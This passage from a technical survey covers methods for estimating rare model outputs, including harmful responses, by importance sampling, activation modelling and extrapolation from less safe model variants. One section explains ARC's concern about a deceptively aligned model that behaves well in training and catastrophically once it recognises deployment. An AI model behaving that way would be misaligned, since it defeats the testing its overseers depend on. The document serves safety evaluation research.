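Each step changes at most one token, so successive inputs are very similar and the recorded inputs are equivalent to far fewer independent draws. With 33 tokens, a walk proposes a change to each position only about 60 times while recording. It can also get stuck at one matching pair. Moving to another means changing one token first, which breaks the match and lowers M, so the walk usually rejects that change.

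ITGIS did better on Wu and Hilton's smallest model and MHIS did better on their largest. Wu and Hilton attribute this to stronger interactions between tokens in larger models. Both methods often gave estimates of exactly zero. The methods succeed only if they find inputs that produce the target, and Wu and Hilton point out that this is the same task as red-teaming, the deliberate search for inputs that make a model misbehave. Any red-teaming method can be used as an importance sampler if the tester can calculate the importance weights.

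### Rare completions of children's stories

Wu and Hilton drew random inputs and took the model's top-scoring token for each one. In deployment, a model usually draws its output at random too, so one prompt can lead to rare outputs. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) studied such outputs in TinyStories-8M, a small model trained on simple children's stories. They used a fixed opening about a rhinoceros and looked at 100-token completions with extreme log-probabilities or extreme scores on the automated readability index, which uses word and sentence length to estimate the reading age a text requires.

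Their proposal distribution multiplies the probability of each completion by exp(−λφ), where φ is the chosen quantity and λ is a bias the tester sets. To sample from it, they cut the current completion at a random point and let the model write a new ending. Because the model itself writes the endings, most terms in the Metropolis–Hastings ratio cancel, and for completions of equal length the chance of accepting the new one depends only on the change in φ. The method therefore doesn't need the model's weights.

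In an example from Dorman and colleagues' conference slides, the walk is biased towards difficult text. It moves from "blue and cloudy. What day is it?" to "blue, radiant and dazzling" with certainty, because the readability index rises from −3.86 to 2.26. A change to "blue, radiant and cloudy" would then lower the index to 0.91, so the walk accepts it with probability 0.87.

The main experiment used ten biases of increasing strength for each tail, with 400,000 samples per bias. Dorman and colleagues discarded the first 10 per cent of each run and dropped any bias for which parallel runs had not settled on the same distribution. They combined the remaining samples with 200,000 plain ones and treated the total, about seven million completions, as draws from one mixture. This requires neighbouring biases to produce overlapping sets of completions, which they also checked. They compared the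 result with about 4.1 million plain completions, which took about the same number of generated tokens.

The weighted samples extended the measured distributions to values that plain sampling never reached. In their slides, Dorman and colleagues report probabilities as low as 10^-14 from roughly a million samples, which they describe as a 10^8-fold improvement. Plain sampling could not confirm probabilities that small, so the evidence for the far tail comes from the weighted runs themselves, and it is mixed. When Dorman and colleagues compared estimates from half of each run with those from the full run, some tail estimates differed by nearly their own size. They conclude that those estimates are probably of the right order of magnitude.

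Extreme values were more common in the measured distributions than a Gaussian would imply. Dorman and colleagues link this to correlations between successive tokens. Many completions with an extreme readability index repeated one syllable dozens of times, and the model gave some of these a high probability. A heuristic estimate that treated the tokens as nearly independent would badly underestimate the probability of such completions.

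Strongly biased walks also often got stuck in repetitive text, because almost any new ending would have a lower index. The method needs φ to change gradually. If φ is only 1 for a harmful completion and 0 for a harmless one, nothing steers the walk toward harmless completions that are closer to being harmful. Dorman and colleagues suggest using a related quantity with many possible values instead, such as a count of suspicious words. The estimate then depends on how well that quantity guides the walk to the real event.

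### Rare harmful responses

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) applied importance sampling to yes-or-no judgements of harm. The study used 313 harmful requests and five models trained to refuse them. Each model's most predictable response was rarely harmful. For Llama-3.1-8B, it was harmful for 1.6 per cent of the requests. But when the model gave 10,000 random responses to each request, 74 per cent of the requests received at least one harmful response.

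Angell and colleagues use a less safe version of the same model as their proposal distribution, because it gives harmful responses more often. They sample responses from it and weight each one by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the less safe one. They tuned the proposal for each model on a tenth of the requests, and compared estimates from 1,000 weighted responses per request with estimates from 10,000 responses sampled directly from the original model. Most of the estimates were close, and overall the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. For harm probabilities of around 10^-4, they report that 500 samples are enough.

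The comparison leaves out every request that produced no harmful response in 10,000 plain samples. Only 27 per cent of the requests to Phi-4 and 18 per cent of those to Olmo-3-7B produced one, so the agreement gives no evidence about most requests to those models. It also gives little evidence about probabilities far below 10^-4, such as the paper's estimate of 5.0 × 10^-12 for one request to Phi-4, which is too small to test with plain samples.

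It also lists an estimate of exactly 0.0 for Qwen2.5-7B. When a second model reworded the same request in 25 ways, one version had an estimated probability of 0.14. Both figures could be right, since rewording often changed the probability by several orders of magnitude. But a language model that samples at random gives nearly every response some positive probability, so the zero probably means that no weighted response counted as harmful or that the total weight was so small that it was recorded as zero.

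Angell and colleagues also mix the original model into the proposal, but they do it at every token. This limits the weights to 1/α per token, and so to (1/α)^L for a response of L tokens. With α = 1/2 and 100 tokens, the limit is about 10^30, which is too large to be useful in practice. Choosing between the two models at random once per response, and sampling the whole response from the chosen model, would restore the limit of 1/α.

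### Extrapolating from a less safe model

Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts* (2026), also use a less safe variant, but they blend its token scores with those of the original model, Qwen 3 4B, instead of reweighting its responses. A number α sets the proportions, where 0 is the less safe variant and 1 is the original. They measure how often the blended model complies with a harmful request at values of α where compliance is fairly common. The logarithm of the compliance rate fell roughly linearly as α rose, so they fit a line to the log rates, using only rates below 50 per cent, and extend it to α = 1.

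The test used requests from a set of 200 that the original model had never complied with in 100 tries. The task was to separate those it complied with at least once in 100,000 tries from those it never complied with. Extrapolation matched plain sampling with up to 30 times fewer responses. This measures how well the method ranks the requests, and the ranking can be good even if the estimated probabilities are all ten times too high.

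Extrapolation also beat importance sampling in the same test. But Pernice and Aranguri drew the weighted responses directly from the less safe variant, whereas Angell and colleagues tuned their proposal first, so it is unclear whether extrapolation would beat a tuned proposal.

The method extends a line, so it can give a positive estimate for an event that never appeared in the original model's responses, but small errors grow along the line. Suppose the compliance rate is 30 per cent at α = 0.5 and 3 per cent at 0.6. Extending the line gives 3 × 10^-6 at α = 1. If the second rate were 6 per cent, the estimate would be 32 times as large, and with 100 responses the difference between 3 and 6 per cent could easily be due to chance.

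More samples reduce this error, but they can't correct for a bend in the line before α = 1. Pernice and Aranguri say they observed the straight-line pattern empirically and that it may not hold elsewhere. An extrapolated figure is therefore a poor standard for judging a heuristic estimate, because if the two disagree, either could be wrong. A weighted average is at least unbiased whenever its proposal covers the event.

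### When search cannot work

Wu and Hilton describe a model for which importance sampling fails. It outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a pseudorandom string of 256 bits. Nobody knows a feasible way to find an input with a chosen hash. Changing one bit of the input changes the hash unpredictably, so the hashes of nearby inputs can't guide a walk toward the chosen one. In practice, an importance sampler would estimate the probability of any particular hash as zero.

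Yet we can estimate the probability without seeing a single example. If we treat the output as 256 independent coin tosses, the probability is 2^-256, or about 10^-77. The same assumption gives about 10^-12 for a hash that starts with 40 zero bits. Sampling can check the assumption on more common events. Among a million random inputs, about 977 should have a hash that starts with ten zero bits, and a count far from that would be evidence against the assumption. A count close to 977 would support the assumption but wouldn't test it for all 256 bits.

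The estimate of 2^-256 is a sensible guess for a hash chosen without reference to the inputs. Suppose the inputs are uniformly random 100-bit strings. A particular hash then has a true probability of either zero or at least 2^-100, and the average over all possible hashes is 2^-256. But if someone hashes one of the inputs and makes the result the target, the true probability is at least 2^-100, about 10^47 times the estimate. Search still could not find the input, and the estimate would stay at 2^-256 unless it took into account how that person chose the target.

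## The 2024 comparison of activation modelling and sampling

Activation modelling estimates an event's probability from a simple model of the activations, so unlike importance sampling, it doesn't have to find inputs that produce the event. Wu and Hilton compared the two approaches on small language models in an October 2024 paper, later presented at ICLR 2025, that introduced the importance samplers ITGIS and MHIS. The importance samplers were more accurate on average. When Wu and Hilton gave their best activation model many more samples, its error stopped falling before it reached the samplers' level, which they attribute to an independence assumption.

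### The set-up

The three models are transformers with one, two and four layers, and the event is again that a chosen target token gets the highest logit. Each model is tested on eight input distributions, which gives 24 settings. All eight distributions draw their tokens independently. One produces strings of hexadecimal digits, another random English words, and another fragments of Python code that end in a colon. A fourth starts with "He screamed:" or "She screamed:" and continues with capital letters and punctuation.

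In each setting, Wu and Hilton chose up to 256 target tokens at random from those with probabilities between 10^-9 and 10^-5. They measured the true probabilities with 2^32 random inputs, about 4.3 billion. A token with a probability of 10^-9 turns up about four times in that many inputs, so its measured probability has a standard error of nearly 50 per cent. At 10^-7, the standard error is about 5 per cent.

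If the targets' probabilities are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, only about 6 per cent of the targets would appear even once in plain sampling with the budget of 65,536 model runs per target.

### Two ways to extrapolate

Both of Wu and Hilton's activation models use activation extrapolation. They fit a distribution to sampled activations and extend it to events that the samples did not contain. The experiment therefore compares two ways of using samples and doesn't directly test estimates deduced from a network's weights alone.

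The simpler model is Gaussian Logit Difference, which Wu and Hilton included as a baseline. For each sampled input, it records how far the target's logit falls below the highest logit. It treats this difference as a Gaussian variable and calculates the probability that it reaches zero. For example, if the difference averages −10 with a standard deviation of 2, zero is five standard deviations above the mean and the estimate is 2.9 × 10^-7. (In practice, they used a slightly different formula that is close to this one in the tails.)

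The estimate is very sensitive to small errors. It would be nearly ten times as large if the standard deviation were 2.2 instead of 2. The shape of the distribution matters even more. The Student-t distribution is a bell-shaped curve with heavier tails than the Gaussian, and its degrees of freedom control how heavy they are. A Student-t distribution with five degrees of freedom and the same mean and standard deviation would make the event about 2,300 times as likely, even though the two curves look much the same near the middle, where nearly all the samples fall.

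Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) uses the model's final activations, the 512 numbers from which it calculates all 48,262 logits. It works as follows:

1. Run the model on n random inputs and record the final activations.
2. Whiten them, which means transforming the coordinates so that each has mean 0 and variance 1 and every pair has covariance 0.
3. Find the shortest whitened activation that would make the model output the target token, and take its direction. If the activations were Gaussian, this would be the most likely activation that produces the target.
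4. Split each sampled activation into a part a along that direction and a part b that contains the rest.
5. Combine the a from every sample with the b from every sample, and report the fraction of these combinations for which the target has the highest logit.

In its last step, QLD presumes that a and b, which whitening has made uncorrelated, are also independent. Pairing every a with every b turns n real activations into n² synthetic ones. With 65,536 samples, that makes about 4.3 billion, as many as the real inputs used to compute the ground truth. For a given b, the target wins when a lies in a certain range, so QLD can sort the values of a and count how many fall in that range instead of checking each pair. The computation then grows only slightly faster than n.

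### Why the split should be even

QLD saves the most samples when a and b contribute about equally to the event. Suppose the target wins only if a falls in a set with probability p_a and b falls in a set with probability p_b. If the two are independent, the event has probability p = p_a × p_b. QLD returns zero unless the samples contain at least one suitable a and one suitable b, which takes about 1/p_a or 1/p_b samples, whichever is larger. For a fixed p, this number is smallest when p_a = p_b = √p, and QLD then needs about p^(-1/2) samples.

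For p = 10^-9, QLD would need about 32,000 samples, roughly half the budget. The full budget would contain on average about two suitable values of a and two of b, so the estimate would still be very noisy. If the split were 10^-7 and 10^-2 instead, QLD would need about ten million samples. If the event depended on a alone, QLD would need a billion, the same as plain sampling.

According to *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, the Alignment Research Center's summary of the work, QLD relies on two assumptions, that this split is even and that a and b are independent. Wu and Hilton chose the direction in step 3 after trying several candidates.

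### Scores

Wu and Hilton scored the estimates with the Itakura–Saito loss, which penalizes underestimates more than overestimates. If the true probability is 10^-7, an estimate of 10^-6 incurs a loss of 1.4 and an estimate of 10^-8 a loss of 6.7, although both are wrong by a factor of ten. The loss is also a proper scoring rule, so reporting one's true expectation gives the lowest expected loss. Someone who thinks 10^-6 and 10^-8 are equally likely should report their average, about 5 × 10^-7.

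To deal with estimates of zero, Wu and Hilton replaced each raw estimate x with

a·x^c + b,

where a, b and c are fitted constants, unrelated to the a and b in QLD. The constant a corrects estimates that are all wrong by the same factor, c stretches or compresses them on a logarithmic scale, and b raises zeros to a small positive number. Wu and Hilton chose the three constants separately for each method and input distribution to minimise the loss, which requires the true probabilities. To limit overfitting, they scored each token with constants fitted to the other tokens.

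After this fit, always returning zero would do about as well as the best constant guess, the average of the targets' true probabilities. ARC uses the constant's score in place of a score for plain sampling, which returns zero for nearly all of these tokens.

The table gives the average losses for the four-layer model. To make them easier to interpret, the last two columns show what the loss would mean if every estimate were wrong by the same factor in the same direction.

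| Method | Average loss | If all too low, by a factor of | If all too high, by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant | 2.62 | 5.3 | 36 |
| Gaussian Logit Difference | 2.48 | 5.1 | 31 |
| QLD | 2.16 | 4.7 | 23 |
| ITGIS | 1.92 | 4.4 | 18 |
| MHIS | 1.48 | 3.8 | 11 |

QLD achieves about 40 per cent of MHIS's improvement over the constant, and the Gaussian baseline achieves about 12 per cent, though MHIS itself is not precise.

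Both importance samplers also beat QLD on average in the smaller models, and QLD beat the Gaussian baseline. The scores varied a lot between input distributions, but QLD had the lowest loss in only one of the 24 settings, the one-layer model with Spanish text.

The comparison used the same budget for each target, which hides an advantage of QLD. Its model runs don't depend on the target, so a tester can reuse one set of 65,536 runs for all 256 targets in a setting. ITGIS and MHIS must search separately for each target, which takes each method about 17 million runs in total.

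### When more samples stop helping

QLD's higher loss at the 65,536-sample budget might mean that it needs more samples, or that its estimate is wrong however many it gets. Wu and Hilton tested this by giving it many more samples. Its loss fell at first, then levelled off above that of the importance samplers.

They attribute the remaining error to QLD's assumption that a and b are independent. As n grows, QLD's estimate approaches the probability that the target would win if a and b came from two unrelated inputs. This is the true probability if a and b are independent. QLD makes no other approximation, so any error that remains with unlimited samples must come from a dependence between a and b. Noise in the ground truth is too small to explain the error, since it adds only about 0.1 to the loss even for the rarest targets.

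The remaining error is therefore evidence of an unmodelled correlation between two quantities whose ordinary correlation is zero. For example, pick a random point on a circle of radius 1, and let a and b be its horizontal and vertical coordinates. They are uncorrelated, and each exceeds 0.9 with probability 0.144. Recombining them as QLD does would give a probability of about 0.021 that both exceed 0.9. The true probability is 0, because a² + b² is always 1. Using a million samples instead of ten thousand would barely change the wrong estimate.

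The language models have a similar constraint, because they rescale each activation to a standard length just before calculating the logits. Combining a large a from one input with a large b from another can produce an activation that no single input could. This could make some rare outputs look too likely.

A dependence can also make the estimate too low. Suppose a and b are each extreme on one input in 10,000, but only among the 1 per cent of inputs that produce unusually large activations. They can still be uncorrelated if the extremes are equally likely to be positive or negative. Within that 1 per cent, each is extreme with probability 1/100. If they are otherwise independent, the overall probability that both are extreme is 1/100 × 1/100 × 1/100 = 10^-6, but QLD would estimate 10^-8.

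### Separating bias from noise

The same test works for other estimators that use samples. With N samples, the mean squared error is typically about

β² + c/N,

where c/N comes from chance and β is the bias that would remain with unlimited samples. Measuring the error at two sample sizes is enough to separate the two. If the error is E1 with N samples and E2 with 4N, then

β² = (4·E2 − E1)/3.

Suppose quadrupling the samples lowers the error from 1.0 to 0.7. Then β² is 0.6, so no number of samples will bring the error below 0.6. If the error had fallen to 0.25, all of the error would have been noise. Itakura–Saito loss doesn't follow this formula exactly, but it also levels off above zero when an estimator is biased.

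Error that persists as the budget grows usually indicates bias, but rare events are an important exception. For an event with a probability of 10^-9, plain sampling nearly always returns zero with a thousand or even a million samples. Its error hardly changes over that range, although the method is unbiased and would improve with a few billion samples. An importance sampler that has found only one of several kinds of triggering input can look equally stable. Before attributing the error to bias, the tester should check that the samples include the cases the estimate depends on.

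Another difficulty is that measuring the error requires the true probability. A tester could use more common events instead, but this assumes that the bias is similar for rare ones and could make QLD look better than it is. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) re-ran the 2024 benchmark and found that QLD usually overestimates, and by more for the rarest targets.

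Parulekar and Liu also separated bias from noise by running QLD five times on each of 264 targets. The typical standard deviation between runs was at most 0.04 on a log-10 scale, or about 10 per cent. The standard deviation of the average error across targets was 0.6 to 1.8, or factors of about 4 to 60. Chance differences between runs therefore explain almost none of QLD's error.

This evidence is weaker if the five runs shared a set of sampled activations. In the main experiments, Parulekar and Liu generated the activations once for each model and input distribution and reused them for every target. Repeated runs on the same activations would show little about how much the estimate changes with a new set, which is QLD's main source of noise. Increasing n avoids this problem because it adds new activations.

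The variation between targets also explains why Wu and Hilton's fit couldn't remove QLD's bias. The fit applies one formula to all the targets in a setting, so it can correct an overestimate they all share. But if the missed dependence is stronger for some tokens than for others, part of the error remains.

### Scoring the raw estimates

The fit also affects which method looks best. In practice, someone estimating a rare probability doesn't know the true values needed to choose the three constants. Parulekar and Liu therefore scored the raw estimates, using a loss that stays finite at zero and has a setting for how much more heavily it penalises underestimates than overestimates. They also fixed a bug in the public QLD code's search for the shortest activation that produces the target, and report that this improved QLD's results.

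The table shows each method's average loss when an overestimate and an underestimate by the same factor are penalized about equally. The last column is for GA-AMLS, a new method from the paper.

| Layers | MHIS | ITGIS | QLD | GA-AMLS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 456 | 225 | 67 | 17 |
| 2 | 453 | 443 | 54 | 51 |
| 4 | 380 | 707 | 47 | 28 |

QLD now beats both importance samplers, ITGIS and MHIS, in 22 of the 24 settings, compared with one in 2024. This is mainly because the samplers often return zero. The loss for an estimate of zero is about 30 if the true probability is 10^-9 and about 3,400 if it is 10^-5. These losses depend on a constant that Parulekar and Liu had to choose. At the largest values they tried, the importance samplers' position relative to the other methods changed, so the size of QLD's lead should be treated with caution.

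QLD's raw estimates are not accurate either. Parulekar and Liu also used a version of their loss that is almost the same as Itakura–Saito loss, and QLD's average loss under it was between about 3 and 6 in 16 of the 24 settings. Overestimating every probability by a factor of about 400 would give a loss of 5. QLD does well partly because this kind of loss penalises overestimates only lightly.

Wu and Hilton's scores measure how well the true probability can be predicted from a method's output after calibration against known answers, while Parulekar and Liu's measure how accurate the output is without calibration. Accuracy without calibration is usually more relevant to checking a heuristic estimate, but a low average loss isn't enough, because some large errors are hard to notice. When an importance sampler returns zero, the tester knows that the search found nothing, but the tester can't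 tell from a QLD estimate alone that it is 400 times too high.

The bug also makes the details of the 2024 result less certain. It affected the choice of direction, and a and b may be more strongly dependent in some directions than in others, so QLD's loss might level off at a lower value with the corrected code. But if it still levelled off above zero, the explanation would be the same.

### Replacing recombination

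GA-AMLS perturbs sampled activations instead of recombining parts of different ones. It starts with 2,000 activations and scores each by how far the target's logit is above or below the highest other logit. It keeps the top 40 per cent, using their lowest score as a threshold, and copies them until there are 2,000 again. It then moves the copies by small random steps, rejecting any step that takes a score below the threshold. It repeats this with higher thresholds until the target's logit is the highest, then multiplies the fractions kept in each round to estimate the probability. An event with a probability of 10^-9 takes about 23 rounds, because 0.4^23 is about 7 × 10^-10.

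The random steps need a distribution for the activations. Parulekar and Liu use a Student-t distribution with five degrees of freedom for each of the 512 whitened coordinates, and again treat the coordinates as independent. They acknowledge that this model can miss dependence in the tails, but argue that an explicit distribution is at least easy to examine and replace.

The researchers tried different distributions on 12 difficult targets from each of three input distributions to see how much the choice matters. For the hexadecimal strings, 11 of the 12 estimates were at least 1,000 times too low with a Gaussian. Only one was that low with a Student-t distribution with five degrees of freedom, and none were with three degrees of freedom, which gives heavier tails.

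A version with five degrees of freedom, in which the coordinates tend to be extreme together, also reduced the number of severe underestimates from one to none. This would be expected if the independent version had missed a correlation in the tails. However, a difference of one target is too small to establish that it did, and the evidence for heavy tails is much stronger.

GA-AMLS had the lowest average loss in the table above, although its lead in the two-layer model is so small that Parulekar and Liu call it a tie. Its advantage is clearest for the rarest targets, where the ground truth is noisiest. When Parulekar and Liu removed targets seen fewer than 20 or 50 times in the 2^32 samples, GA-AMLS no longer beat QLD in every model. It is also slow, taking 408 seconds per estimate in the two-layer model, compared with 132 for MHIS, 72 for ITGIS and 1.3 for QLD. QLD's time excludes the initial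 sampling, which all its targets share.

### How far the results generalise

The experiments cover only the narrow case of independent input tokens, and ARC points out that real prompts aren't like this. ITGIS requires independence by definition, and independence makes MHIS much easier to run. QLD uses only the final activations, so it would work unchanged on inputs from any source that can be sampled. It is hard to guess whether QLD would be more or less accurate on inputs with correlated tokens, because the correlations could create new dependences between a and b.

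The outputs are also unrealistically simple. ARC notes that a filter could block a single unwanted token. The outputs that worry people are usually long, such as a harmful plan carried out over many steps. Judging such outputs with a second model would still give a well-defined yes-or-no event. Angell and colleagues, Dorman and colleagues, and Pernice and Aranguri studied longer outputs in 2026, but they didn't estimate the outputs' probabilities with a model of the activations. Parulekar and Liu used the same three small models as Wu and Hilton and leave open whether their findings hold at modern scale.

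ARC says that more advanced samplers, such as twisted sequential Monte Carlo, might have beaten ITGIS and MHIS in the 2024 experiment, but that it didn't try them because it was more interested in activation extrapolation. The gap between sampling and activation modelling could therefore have been larger. But QLD is also a crude method, since it uses only the last activations and divides them into two parts. Its result is weak evidence of what a more detailed model of the network could achieve.

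Some later work has improved the samplers. *Optimizing Importance Sampling Methods for Rare Output Estimation in LLMs*, a workshop poster, proposes a variant of MHIS with delayed acceptance. Delayed acceptance usually means screening each suggested step with a quick approximation before doing the full calculation.

Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, combine sampling with information from activations. Their method draws text only from the original model. It regularly pauses, uses the model's internal representations to identify partial responses that look more likely to lead to the rare event, and moves more of the sampling budget to them. They report better efficiency and reliability than plain sampling on safety-related tasks, with both small and large models.

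Using activations to choose which partial responses to copy is safer than using them as QLD does. In standard weighted ensemble methods, each partial response has a weight that is divided among its copies, so the estimate is correct on average even if the method copies the wrong responses. Misleading activations waste samples and make the estimate noisier, but more samples will reduce the noise. In QLD, the model of the activations determines the answer, so an unmodelled correlation causes an error that more samples can't remove.

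### Why ARC still prefers activation modelling

ARC continued to favour activation modelling after the importance samplers did better in its comparison. One reason is that searching for an input that causes a behaviour sometimes can't succeed, as in the SHA-256 example. Wu and Hilton's conference slides describe activation extrapolation as "non-constructive" because it can estimate how likely a behaviour is without finding such an input.

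ARC's main concern is a deceptively aligned model, one that behaves well in training and badly once it recognises that it has been deployed. A tester might not be able to construct an input that convinces the model it has been deployed, so ARC suggests using an input distribution broad enough to give every possible deployment input a nonzero probability, and then estimating how often the model would behave catastrophically. Catastrophic behaviour could be very rare under this distribution because the distribution is so broad, and a search might never find an example.

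The other reason is that an activation model could provide a training signal even when nobody can find an input that causes the bad behaviour. If an estimate changes smoothly with the model's weights, a developer can train the model to make the estimate smaller. With importance sampling, this amounts to finding inputs that cause the bad behaviour and training on them, which developers already do and call adversarial training.

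QLD's levelling-off is a problem for this plan. Training lowers the estimate, but the true probability also falls only if the estimate tracks it. An estimator that assumes a and b are independent can't detect whether training has made them more likely to be extreme together, so training could lower the estimate by making each less extreme on its own while the true probability stayed the same or rose. ARC describes QLD as an early proof of concept and hopes that more accurate activation models, such as those inspired by layer-by-layer modelling, will do better.

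## Correcting the estimate after a correlation is found

After finding that twenty clauses share the variable x1, a tester must decide how to correct the estimate. The table shows the estimates that several corrections produce for this formula, whose exact probability is 0.502.

| Repair | Estimate |
|---|---|
| None (treat all clauses as independent) | 0.069 |
| Condition on how many variables are true | 0.13 |
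| Add one correction for each pair of clauses | 0.34 |
| Also add corrections for combinations of separate pairs | 1.31 |
| Multiply by one correction for each pair | 3.2 |
| Condition on x1 | 0.502 |

The three repairs that use pairs all start from the same correct covariances, yet two of them give impossible probabilities.

### Correcting for pairs

Each clause equals its mean, 7/8, plus a deviation that averages zero. Multiplying out the twenty clauses and averaging gives the original estimate, (7/8)^20, plus a term for every pair of clauses, every set of three, and so on. Each pair contributes (7/8)^18 times its covariance of 1/64, which is 1/49 of the original estimate. Adding the 190 pair terms therefore multiplies the original 0.069 by 1 + 190/49, or about 4.9, which raises the estimate to 0.34.

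The remaining error comes from products of four or more deviations, since products of three average zero. Adding the 4,845 products of four brings the estimate to 0.48, and adding the 38,760 products of six brings it to 0.500.

Any two clauses are true together 50/49 times as often as independence implies. The multiplying version applies that factor once for each of the 190 pairs, which multiplies the estimate by 46, because it treats the pairs as separate effects when they all come from one variable. The version that gives 1.31 uses the cumulant formula with all cumulants above the covariances set to zero. The covariances alone don't determine which version to use. Christiano and colleagues describe the same problem for three events, where someone knows how each pair interacts and has to guess the probability that all three occur. They consider it the largest difficulty that separates formalising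 heuristic arguments from formalising proofs.

Adding pair corrections works well when there are few factors and the dependence is weak. With two factors, the corrected estimate is exact. For the formula with three clauses and five variables, the corrections lower the estimate from 0.670 to 0.629, and the true value is 0.625.

The method needs only the covariances, not an explanation of them. But if the covariances come from running the whole computation, the same runs also give the average output. It takes about 600 samples to start picking out the correlated pairs of clauses, and the average output of those samples has a standard error of 0.02, so the estimate of 0.34 would be unnecessary. Pair corrections are more useful when the final event is too rare to sample, or when the covariances come from the network's weights.

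### Conditioning on the cause

Conditioning means making a separate estimate for each value of the variable that causes the correlation, then averaging the results. Christiano and colleagues quote a rule from Terence Tao that if events have an obvious correlation and no others are suspected, they should be treated as independent once the cause of the correlation is known. For the twenty clauses, conditioning on x1 gives the exact probability because they share no other variable.

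This repair requires knowing the cause, which a table of covariances doesn't provide. It also gets slow when there are many causes, because each shared bit doubles the number of cases. Twenty bits make about a million. Fixing only some of the bits can leave most of the error. In the three-clause formula, fixing only x2 gives an estimate of 0.656, which is less accurate than the pair correction. To get the exact answer, the tester also has to fix x3 when x2 is true and x4 when x2 is false, which makes four cases.

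### Counting true variables, and regression

A large formula may have thousands of slightly unbalanced variables, too many to correct for one by one. For 3-CNF formulas, the Alignment Research Center describes two methods that take less work.

One correction is to condition on the number of true variables. If variables mostly appear without negation, assignments with many true variables tend to satisfy many clauses, so assuming independence gives too low an estimate. The method calculates each clause's probability when m of the n variables are true, multiplies these probabilities, and averages the product over m. For the twenty clauses, the result is only 0.13, because the method treats all 41 variables alike and so doesn't capture how much depends on x1.

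The result also depends on the arbitrary choice of which value of each variable to call true. Replacing a variable by its negation throughout a formula doesn't change the fraction of satisfying assignments, but it changes the number of true variables in each assignment. If half the variables appear only negated and the other half only unnegated, their effects on the count cancel, and the method can miss the imbalance completely.

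The other method makes one estimate for each variable, conditioning on that variable alone, and combines the estimates by linear regression. The Center chooses the weights to minimise the average squared error over a reference class of formulas with the same variables in the same places but random negations. Eric Neyman's thesis, *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), gives the details. For the twenty clauses, the estimate that conditions on x1 is already exact, so the regression can use that estimate alone.

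A linear combination adds effects that should be multiplied. Suppose a formula contains two groups of twenty clauses, each with its own shared variable. The true probability is 0.502², or 0.252. Assuming independence gives 0.0048, and conditioning on just one of the shared variables gives 0.035. The regression adds the two increases of 0.030 to the independence estimate of 0.0048, giving 0.065.

The regression estimate can also fall below 0 or above 1. If each group's shared variable is negated in ten clauses and unnegated in the other ten, the group's true probability is (3/4)^10, about 19 per cent below the independence estimate. The regression subtracts 19 per cent of the starting value for each group, so with six groups the estimate is negative. The Center suggests cutting off impossible values or using logistic regression, which keeps the estimate between 0 and 1, but says that any choice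 gives up some other desirable property. On average over the reference class, the linear version still has a lower squared error than the method that counts true variables.

### Measuring what the model leaves out

All of these repairs need some knowledge of the structure. A tester without that knowledge can measure the error from samples and add it to the estimate. This works best when the heuristic model predicts an output for each input, not just an overall average.

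Let f(x) be the computation's output, g(x) the model's prediction for the same input, and G the average of g, calculated without sampling. With N random inputs, the corrected estimate is

G + (1/N) Σ [f(x_i) − g(x_i)].

Statisticians call g a control variate. If G is right, the estimate is correct on average however bad the model is, and its variance is

[Var(f) + Var(g) − 2Cov(f, g)] / N.

This variance is smaller than plain sampling's Var(f)/N only if Cov(f, g) is more than half of Var(g). To avoid increasing the variance, the tester can multiply both g and G by a constant b. Setting b = Cov(f, g)/Var(g) minimizes the variance, reducing it to (1 − ρ²)Var(f)/N, where ρ is the correlation between f and g.

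For the twenty clauses, let the control variate g be the number of false clauses. Its mean is exactly 2.5, because means add whether or not the clauses are independent. Its correlation with the output f is −0.88, so a thousand samples are as good as about 4,400 plain ones. A tester who suspects that x1 is important can instead let g be 1 when x1 is true and 0 otherwise, so that its mean is exactly 1/2. This g differs from f on only 0.16 per cent of inputs, so a thousand samples are as good as about 158,000 plain ones. For the small ReLU network whose output C had a true mean of 0.167, using X² as the control variate, with its known mean of 1, reduces the variance by a factor of about 21.

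The comparison with plain sampling also has to include the time it takes to calculate g. If g takes a tenth as long as a full run, the method is worthwhile when |ρ| is above about 0.3. The method beats the uncorrected estimate once its standard error is smaller than that estimate's error.

If the heuristic provides only a single number h, then g(x) = h for every input, so h cancels out of the formula and only the sample average remains. The tester can instead take a weighted average of h and the sample average. If the heuristic's expected error is τ and one output has standard deviation σ, then h should get the same weight as σ²/τ² samples. For the circuit that depends on 1,024 random patterns, σ²/τ² is 1,024, and averaging h with 1,024 real samples halves the variance. But this relies on τ being right. An estimate that has failed its test probably has a much larger error than τ, so the tester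 shouldn't average it in.

An error in G is more dangerous, because taking more samples doesn't reduce it. In the extreme case, the tester uses the formula itself as the model, so g = f, and calculates G by assuming independence. The difference f − g is then always zero, and the estimate stays at 0.069 with an apparent standard error of zero. The tester can detect the error by comparing the sampled average of g with G, which is the original discrepancy test applied to the model.

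If f and g differ only on rare inputs that the samples don't contain, the measured correction is zero. The tester then has to estimate the difference by sampling from a proposal distribution that makes those inputs more common.

### Whether a measured correction is enough

A control variate can close the gap between the heuristic estimate and the sampled one without explaining it. The Alignment Research Center also wants an explanation, so if a network outputs 1 on all 100 inputs tried, the Center still wants an estimate of 100/2^n until there is a structural reason for a higher one.

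If a network outputs only 0 or 1, a statistician who saw 100 ones from 100 random inputs would estimate its average output at about 1. If the true average were below 0.97, the chance of that result would be less than 5 per cent. With 100 input bits, 100/2^n is about 10^-28, which is far too low an estimate of how often the network outputs 1. The Center doesn't defend this estimate as accurate. It believes that if the network always outputs 1, a short explanation exists, and that the estimator should return 1 only when given that explanation.

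The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one researcher's personal account, turns this into the rule that an estimator must never assume that unobserved behaviour resembles observed behaviour. The rule covers the whole model, the correlation between two neurons, and any complicated object someone constructs from the model. It excludes control variates, because f − g is such an object and the method assumes that its average over the samples holds elsewhere.

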